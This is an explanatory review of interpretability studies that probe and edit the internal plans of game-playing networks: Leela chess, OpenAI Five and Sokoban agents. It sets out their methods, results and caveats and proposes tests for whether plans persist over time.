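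According to the commenter, look-ahead, unlike pattern matching, works on unfamiliar combinations. A network that follows the moves and then examines the final position can notice that a bishop blocks the mate, even if it never saw that defence in training.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for any rook on the h-file, for rook mates in general, or for still broader classes of position. He thought Leela was somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads as mechanisms it uses across many kinds of position. Cruz's finding that L12H12 works at several depths supports this view somewhat, though Cruz says his experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

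The commenter later tested the network on composed chess problems, whose solutions are usually meant to be hard to guess and whose positions look unlike those in ordinary games. The commenter started with 193,704 problems from a German chess composition society and selected 1,895 in which White had exactly one winning move. The network chose that move slightly more than half the time.

Leela's network also estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss, so the commenter could check whether it gave a high chance of winning when it chose the winning move. On problems with a forced mate, its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40 percent when it chose the right move and about 30 percent when it didn't. If the network had found the mate, the estimate should have been close to 100 percent. When White was far enough behind in material, the estimate fell to nearly zero even on problems the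 network solved. The network also solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, although deeper mates should be harder for a player that calculates.

The comparison by depth is the weaker part of this evidence. As the commenter notes, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, because their composers have fewer later moves to make striking. The result could therefore reflect surprise alone.

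Jenner replied that the network probably found many of the first moves by luck, which would explain the low winning chances it estimated. It can choose a correct move because the move looks natural, yet miss the reason it works, so the estimate stays low. His own puzzles exclude many such cases because the weak network would often have chosen a natural-looking move too. The commenter had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected problems these networks are bad at.

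A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), gives another reason for caution about the estimated winning chances. In one puzzle, White can force mate with a queen sacrifice. The network put White's winning chance at only 12.3 percent before the sacrifice and 100 percent after it. Yet when the network evaluated the position before the sacrifice, that move was the most probable one in most of its middle layers. The estimate can therefore miss a win even when other parts of the network favour the winning move. The example doesn't show how those layers found the sacrifice, and they could have done so by recognising a pattern.

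The two sides ended up fairly close. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of the network's strength and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. The commenter accepted that the results fit a network that relies mostly on pattern recognition and partly on look-ahead. They still disagreed about how far the network's mechanisms would carry over to new combinations.

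To test this, the commenter proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate. The training examples for mate prediction would omit one type of mate, but those for move prediction would include it. A network that looks ahead could follow its own predicted moves to the mate, whereas one that relies on patterns would miss it. The commenter expected the network to recognise few or none of the omitted mates. Jenner expected it to succeed if the type was narrow, but was less sure about a broad type, such as every mate on the back row.

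### Solutions that the final layers override

A network may find the right line but not play it. Sandmann and colleagues showed this by reading the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the network's usual final step. In a tournament between these versions, the Elo rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the next-to-last and 2268 for the full network.

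In many puzzles, a middle layer chose the solution but the full network didn't. In one, a winning rook sacrifice reached a probability of 88 percent in the middle layers but ended at 12 percent, behind two rook moves that gave up no material. Sandmann and colleagues call such puzzles "forgotten." Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 percent when it was given the position reached by the correct earlier moves.

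They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third half-move again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Setting the key weight in L12H12 to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, as it had for solved ones. A probe found the third half-move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute to the right move's lower starting probability.

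They conclude that look-ahead works normally in these positions and that something later in the network overrides it. In one test, they took the puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first in the next-to-last layer. When they removed the one weight in L12H12, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, so at least some of the correct choices in this group depended on information from the third half-move.

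Most forgotten solutions are risky-looking moves. A sacrifice occurs in 87.3 percent of the puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3 percent. To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the researchers used measures from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of each king and the threats each side faces. For a measure *c*, a layer's preference is the average change that its moves would produce,

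Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) [*c*(*s*′) − *c*(*s*)],

where π(*m*) is the probability the layer gives to move *m* and *s*′ is the position after it. Early and middle layers leaned towards attack, and late layers towards safety.

Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved, so its score rose from 88.6 to about 92 percent. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

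The intervention is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures, but it may do more than remove an override. With the intervention, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Most forgotten solutions are sacrifices, so a network that became more likely to sacrifice would find many of them even without recovering a line from its middle layers.

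The researchers also checked whether training had taught the network to prefer the wrong moves. Leela's policy network learns to imitate the results of a search. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The network's general preference for safe moves, which is useful in most games, probably carries over to positions where those moves are wrong.

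An investigator who decodes a future line should therefore also check which move the network plays. In a forgotten puzzle, the network doesn't play the first move of the decoded line, so neither the opponent's reply nor a change of aim on a later turn can explain the failure.

### Whether the same line returns at the next move

The retrained Leela network keeps no memory between moves, unlike the recurrent agents that play Dota 2 and Sokoban. These experiments can therefore show look-ahead within a single move, but not an aim that lasts from one move to the next. After White's knight moves to g6 and Black captures it, the network has to find the rook move to h4 again from the new position, whether by a general procedure or from learned patterns.

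The probe by Jenner and colleagues allows one comparison between moves. The researchers kept only puzzles in which the network also plays the correct third half-move when its turn comes, so whenever the probe predicts the right square, it predicts where the network will move on its next turn. It did so in 92 percent of test puzzles. But because the researchers had excluded every puzzle in which the network would have gone on to choose a different move, this figure is little help in estimating how often the network's lines change in ordinary play.

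A better measurement would use positions with several good continuations and decode the line twice. Suppose White's knight is on d2, and the probes decode a line in which it goes to f1, g3 and f5 on the first, third and fifth half-moves. After the knight reaches f1 and Black makes the expected reply, the investigator decodes the line again. The knight's move to f5 should now be the third half-move. If the probes instead decode a route through e3 to d5, the line has changed.

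Let *t*₅(*s*₀) be the landing square of the fifth half-move as decoded at the start, and *t*₃(*s*₂) that of the third half-move as decoded two half-moves later. The agreement between the lines is

A = share of positions in which *t*₅(*s*₀) = *t*₃(*s*₂).

Probe errors will lower this figure. To use invented numbers, if the first reading is right 70 percent of the time and the second 90 percent, and their errors are independent, both will be correct in only about 63 percent of positions even if the line never changes. The existing probes also learned from puzzles with one clear solution. For quieter positions, the investigator would need to train new probes on the moves the network goes on to play, and test them on separate games.

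The Leela experiments above each decode a single position, so they don't provide this measurement. A high value of A wouldn't prove that a plan persists, just as a player matching its own rollout wouldn't prove it. A low value would be more informative because it would show that the network keeps switching between lines even while its moves look coherent.

To look for carry-over, the investigator could return to the original network, which receives the seven preceding positions and which Sandmann and colleagues mainly used. Before retraining it, Jenner and colleagues tried replacing those positions with zeros, copies of the current board, or an invented history. The network's output usually changed little but sometimes a lot, and they couldn't tell why. They mention the possibility that the opponent's last move helps the network recognise threats.

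Those sensitive positions would be a good place to start the swapped-history test, using real histories that point to g3 or e3. The investigator could record the network's move and also decode its line. If the move and the line both followed the history under the same controls as before, that would be evidence of carry-over. But seven half-moves include at most four by White, so the network could only keep an aim for longer than that through the board itself.

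## Decoding and altering long-lasting plans in Dota 2 and Sokoban agents

A recurrent agent carries a hidden state from each step to the next, so it isn't limited to a few past positions and could keep an aim for a whole game without leaving a trace on the board. An investigator can copy, wipe or edit this hidden state, or move it into another game, while keeping the board the same. This allows a much more direct test for carry-over. Researchers have looked for plans inside recurrent agents that play Dota 2 and others that play Sokoban.

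### Reading objectives from OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, each team tries to break into the other's base and destroys towers on the way. Games average about 40 minutes. OpenAI Five, the agent that played the world champions in April 2019, acts more than seven times a second, so an attack on a tower can take hundreds of actions. The agent may choose the tower a minute ahead and bring its characters together for the attack. Or it may repeatedly do as much damage as it can in the next few seconds, and reach the tower because the fighting moves there.

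In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for longer plans in the agent's hidden state. They trained decoders, small neural networks that use the hidden state to predict future events, such as a character reaching part of the map or destroying a tower. These decoders are probes with several layers, so they can do more computation of their own than the simplest probes.

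The decoder has to learn how far away each event is, so the researchers gave every moment *t* a label:

y_t = max(γ·y_{t+1}, x_t).

Here *x*_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before a tower falls and is multiplied by γ for each step further back. If two towers are about to fall, the label depends only on the one that falls first, because the formula takes the maximum. Raiman and colleagues used γ = 1 − 1/900. If this factor applies to each of the agent's steps, the label is about 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away, 0.6 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. A low output can mean either that an event is far off or that it is unlikely.

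OpenAI trained the agent on 34-second slices of play, so the true label for an event after the end of a slice wasn't available. Instead, the researchers took the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice and discounted it backwards. A label for an attack 90 seconds away therefore depends on the decoder's predictions at two or more slice boundaries.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. Decoders trained on later versions of the agent correctly predicted objectives further ahead, and they conclude that the final agent plans objectives 30 to 90 seconds in advance. In one game against the champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the agent's team was about to attack them. By then the decoders also predicted attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which followed 29 seconds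 later.

In the other game, the decoders first predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. As the team approached it, the decoders also predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of the enemy base. When an enemy character came to defend that tower 36 seconds later, the decoders stopped predicting a continued attack. A player that drops a plan once it is blocked would produce this result, but so would decoders that forecast the fighting well, because a defended tower is less likely to fall whether or not anyone planned to attack it.

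All of this evidence is predictive. Raiman and colleagues report no intervention on the hidden state and no baseline decoder that receives the raw observations instead. A spectator who sees five characters walking towards a poorly defended tower can also predict the attack. The decoders also predicted events that the agent surely didn't plan, such as its own characters' deaths and the loss of its own buildings. In one case, a decoder predicted that a character would die, but the character narrowly escaped. A hidden state can therefore contain a forecast of an event without an intention to bring it about.

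OpenAI's training method is another reason for caution. It traced errors back through only 2.1 seconds of play, so it never directly taught the network to store something for use a minute later. The network may have learned to do so anyway, but the decoders alone can't show that it did.

A fair baseline would be a decoder of the same size that receives several recent observations. If it received only the latest one, the hidden state would have an advantage merely because it stores information about opponents who have gone out of view. If the hidden state still predicted the next tower much better than this baseline, the investigator could edit it to favour a different tower and see whether the team went there. An agent that only maximises damage over the next few seconds shouldn't cross the map for a tower it can't yet attack.

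### Three conditions for planning in Sokoban

These checks are easier in Sokoban, where nothing on the board is hidden. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the agent updates all three layers three times, in rounds called ticks. The researchers trained it with rewards alone, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. It solved 97.3 percent of levels it hadn't seen.

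They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence its actions.

A plan could meet these conditions even if the agent made a new one before every move. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with no memory between moves, which improved its routes from layer to layer within a single move. Showing that a plan lasts therefore requires separate evidence, most of which comes from what happens to the plan over several steps.

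### Reading the route square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plans on the squares they involve. They defined two concepts for each square. *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. The value of each concept is one of the four directions or "never". The researchers could assign the correct values only after watching the agent finish the level.

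They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, to predict these values from the agent's memory. The smallest probe used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, and a larger one used a 3-by-3 patch of squares. Baseline probes of the same shape received the raw board instead.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of a probe's predictions of a value that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of real cases it finds:

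F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The table gives the average F1 over the five values, using the last layer of the agent's memory.

| Concept and probe | Agent's memory | Raw board |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, one square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction, 3-by-3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction, 3-by-3 patch | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The agent's memory at a single square predicted the future better than the board in the whole patch around that square. Adding the surrounding squares improved the baseline's predictions from the board far more than it improved predictions from memory, which suggests that the agent stores most of the information about a square at that square.

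The baseline is fairly weak, though, because its probe gets only one square of the board as input, while the agent's memory at that square can reflect the whole level. The comparison makes it unlikely that the probe on the agent's memory computed the route itself, but it doesn't show that the route is hard to predict from the full board. A powerful enough network could predict much of the route from the board by learning to solve Sokoban as the agent does.

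The researchers also used the same method to reject the idea that the agent stores a list of actions, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better when given a layer's entire memory than when given the board. The agent seems to store what will happen on each square, but not a simple record of when it will happen.

### How routes grow and change

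Bush and colleagues used the box probe to draw the agent's intended routes after each tick. The routes, often several at a time, grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

Some routes changed before the agent moved. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut it off from another box. After a few more ticks, the probe showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and the agent changed the route of the box that could go to a different one.

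The researchers also altered levels while the agent was playing them. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent took it in three of five examples and kept its old route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for alternatives.

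In those two cases, the agent didn't switch to the new route even though the current board favoured it, as we would expect if it had stored the old route. But a memoryless agent might also have missed the shorter route, and the examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator could give a copy of the agent the changed board with an empty memory. If the copy usually found the shorter route and the original didn't, the stored route would be the likely cause.

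### One level worked through

In one type of level, the agent starts below a box. The square directly above the box is both a target and the only entrance to a long corridor. A second box and a second target are at the far end.

Pushing the nearby box up onto the target earns an immediate reward, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent has to push the box aside first, go through the corridor to deal with the other box, and then come back.

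With a corridor 14 squares long, the agent makes the tempting move if it has to act straight away. Early on, the path decoded by the probe for the agent's own movements goes straight up into the nearby box, and a second path has only started to grow backward from the box at the far end. If the researchers make the agent wait, this second path grows back along the corridor to the entrance. The agent's path then has to cross the target square, so the box can't stay there. The decoded plan changes to pushing the box to the right, and the agent solves the level.

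The time this takes depends on the corridor's length. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three waiting steps, or nine extra ticks, when it was 14 squares long. A fixed rule such as "don't push boxes into doorways" wouldn't explain why longer corridors need more time.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether an edit could replace the waiting time. They used 200 levels of this kind, all of which the agent failed when it had to act immediately. They changed its memory at the entrance square to represent the agent stepping onto it, as if the planned path already extended back that far. This edit worked well in the second layer, allowing the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Editing the planned direction of the nearby box in that layer did no better than a random change, though the same edit was much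 more effective in the third layer.

### Steering the agent to another route

In their main intervention, the researchers tried to make the agent follow a plan it would normally reject. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and used the probes to find the vector that represents each value in the agent's memory. At every step, they added the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate movement at the first square of the long route, until the agent or the box had passed.

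The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers also added random directions of about the same size.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Random edit | Box goes the long way | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

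The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied greatly between sets of random directions. Any large change on the short route may make the agent less likely to take it. The comparison with random edits makes the 56 percent success rate less impressive. The 200 levels of each type are also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

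Still, the trained directions did much better in most cases, and the decoded route changed along with the agent's behaviour. This is good evidence for the third condition but weaker evidence of persistence. The researchers kept marking the short route as "never" for the whole level, so the agent might have returned to it if they had stopped.

### Which decoded facts drive the moves

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent on harder levels. They say that a network causally represents a plan if a simple probe can read the network's future actions from its current state and changing that state changes the actions as the probe predicts. Their probe for box movements was over 90 percent accurate up to 50 steps ahead.

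The researchers also trained probes for other facts, then edited the memory to change each one and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. For the average figure, they aimed for a particular new direction or object. For the best-case figure, they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping a box.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Average effect of edits | Best case |
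|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent moves from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but editing the representation it decoded had almost no effect. The next box may follow from the routes the agent has stored, rather than from a separate representation that the agent uses. An investigator who only used probes would have counted both the next box and the direction as parts of the plan.

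The 7.1 percent for the agent's own movements doesn't necessarily conflict with the success rates of over 90 percent that Bush and colleagues found, because the tests differed. Bush and colleagues used levels with two workable paths and edited several squares for as long as necessary. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square in ordinary difficult levels, where the alternative was often a bad move and the rest of the memory still favoured the old route.

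The agent's behavior after an edit is more relevant to persistence. When two options were equally good, the researchers could lock the agent into either one. When they forced it onto a worse plan and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better one and followed that. Both results fit a persistent plan. The researchers don't report how often the agent keeps an implanted plan after the edits stop when another plan is equally good.

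### Thinking time and walking in circles

Extra time helps this agent too. Six waiting steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and they helped more in levels with long solutions. Without the waiting steps, the agent placed the first box about four steps too early in levels where doing so can ruin the solution. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan became longer and more accurate while the agent waited.

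The agent sometimes gains time by walking in a circle. Its decoded plan changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers trained an agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it stood still for more of its waiting time but spent the same total number of steps in cycles. This suggests that it was using the time and not just wandering.

The agent may be forming a plan while it moves in circles, though someone who saw only its moves would probably conclude that it had none. An investigator should therefore check what happens inside the network before treating wasted moves as evidence against planning.

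### Where the agent stores its routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the plan without a probe. The agent's memory has 96 channels, each a board-shaped grid with one number per square. Many channels stand for a single direction. For example, a high number on a square in one channel means the agent will push a box right from there. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of a route and called them path channels.

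They then tested whether the agent needs the information these channels carry from earlier steps. They set a channel's stored value to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation alone, which removed older information but kept what the agent could quickly work out again. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the number of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

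So the agent depends heavily on stored information about its route, although that information could be an unfinished calculation instead of a settled plan.

Squares that the agent uses twice offer better evidence of a settled plan. The agent's short-term channels hold moves up to about 10 steps away, and its long-term channels hold moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose the agent has to push one box right from a square and, much later, push another box down from the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a long-term channel holds the later push while a short-term channel holds the earlier one. After the first push, the later one moves into the short-term channel. The agent has therefore kept an intended move through many other actions, including a different move on the same square.

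The experiment closest to a swapped-history test used a level with two routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. The researchers started the agent with both routes partly written into its memory. When each route was missing two squares, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Only the memory differed between the two cases, so it determined which route the agent took. This is direct evidence of carry-over, although it comes from one specially built level and the researchers, not the agent, wrote the routes.

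### How routes spread and compete

The same study explains how the routes grow. The network repeatedly applies small tables of weights, called kernels, to every square and its neighbours. If a channel holds "push right" on one square, a kernel copies it to the next square along. Weaker kernels start a turn by passing the value to a channel for another direction. Some kernels extend routes forward from boxes, and others extend them backward from targets.

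Walls put negative numbers in the path channels. The kernels spread these too, so a route that runs into a wall weakens backward from the blocked end, and another route can take its place. The researchers tested this by finding cases where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative number and making that number positive. This stopped the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 percent in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative numbers have other uses in those channels.

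One of those uses is to choose between routes. Directions on the same square suppress one another, so a direction that is slightly stronger quickly suppresses the others completely. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

These results bear on a disagreement about the second condition. Bush and colleagues believe that the agent searches for plans and evaluates them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it doesn't search by comparing the predicted values of several plans, because they couldn't find where it stored such values. They later found competing routes and a crude way to choose between them. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first, but in the two-route experiment it took the longer one when that had a head start. Whether this counts as evaluation depends on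 how much a plan's predicted outcome has to affect the choice. The agent clearly rejects routes that hit walls, but there is much less evidence that it compares two workable routes by how good their results would be.

Editing the path channels directly worked better than editing based on probes. Direct edits to the box channels produced a new action in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the earlier probe. For the channels that represent the agent's movement, the figures were 53.2 percent and 20.7 percent. The probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

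Four agents trained from different random starting points had similar channels, kernels and competition between routes. But they all had the same design and played the same game, and a memory shaped like the board is unusually convenient for storing routes. The researchers also can't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its route for no good reason.

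### A procedure for other games

The Sokoban studies suggest how an investigator could look for lasting plans in another recurrent agent.

The first step is to write down a few aims that the agent might store, such as "the next tower this team attacks within 90 seconds". Bush and colleagues give the example of Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball and the aim could be which bricks to remove with the next ten hits. It is also worth including a rival idea about how the agent stores its aims, such as a list of timed actions, an idea that failed in Sokoban.

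The investigator then trains probes and compares each with three baseline probes of the same size. The first receives the raw observations, the second the activations of an untrained copy of the network, and the third the activations of the trained network after its memory has been wiped. The third is the most useful for testing persistence, because if a probe can read the aim equally well without the memory, the agent can work it out from the current position and doesn't need to have kept it.

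To measure how long plans last, let S(*k*) be the share of decoded plans that the probe still reads *k* steps later, counting only those that remain unfinished and possible. As in the proposed comparison of Leela's lines, probe errors make plans seem to change more often than they do. Counting a change only when the new plan appears in several consecutive readings reduces this problem.

The reasons an agent abandons its plans matter as much as how often it does so. Suppose an investigator decodes 200 plans to attack a tower. The team carries out 110, gives up 45 when the enemy defends, drops 20 for a clearly better target and drops 25 for no visible reason. Excluding the 65 plans dropped because of a defense or a better target, the team follows through on 110 of 135, or 81 percent. If a copy of the agent with no stored aim would have attacked the same towers 75 percent of the time, only the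 6-point difference is evidence of persistence.

Finally, the investigator edits the stored aim and watches what the agent does. The edit should favour an alternative about as good as the original and stop after a step or two. If the agent keeps pursuing the new aim after the edit stops, its memory is maintaining that aim. Recurrent agents also allow a cleaner test that needs no probe directions. The investigator finds two games that have reached the same board with different decoded plans, swaps the hidden states, and checks whether each agent now follows the plan that came with its new hidden state.

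### False results to guard against

A probe can compute the plan itself instead of reading it from the agent's network. The more layers and inputs a probe has, the more of the game it can learn from its training examples, so this is a greater risk for the OpenAI Five decoders than for the one-square Sokoban probes. If a probe does nearly as well on the untrained network, most of its accuracy comes from its own computation.

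Sometimes the board alone determines what the probe has to predict. A box in a narrow corridor can only move along it, and the agent will never push a box off a wall square. Even the one-square baseline of Bush and colleagues scored 0.96 for "never" in the box concept, so a high score for "never" from the agent's memory is little evidence of a plan. The investigator should score the probe separately on positions where at least two aims are reasonable and the baselines make no confident prediction.

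An intervention may also change behaviour only because it disrupts play. Bush and colleagues found that edits became less effective when they were too strong, probably because they pushed the agent's memory into states that never normally occur. A drop in performance or a different next move is therefore not enough to show that an edit changed the agent's plan. The agent should carry out the plan that the investigator wrote into its memory, play competently while doing so, and do this much more often than after random edits of the same size.

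An edit can reliably control an agent's next move without changing its plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels that hold only the agent's next action, they controlled that action 99.7 percent of the time, their highest score. Those channels come just before the network's output, so editing them is close to making the move for the agent. An edit to a plan should also change moves several steps later, after the editing has stopped.
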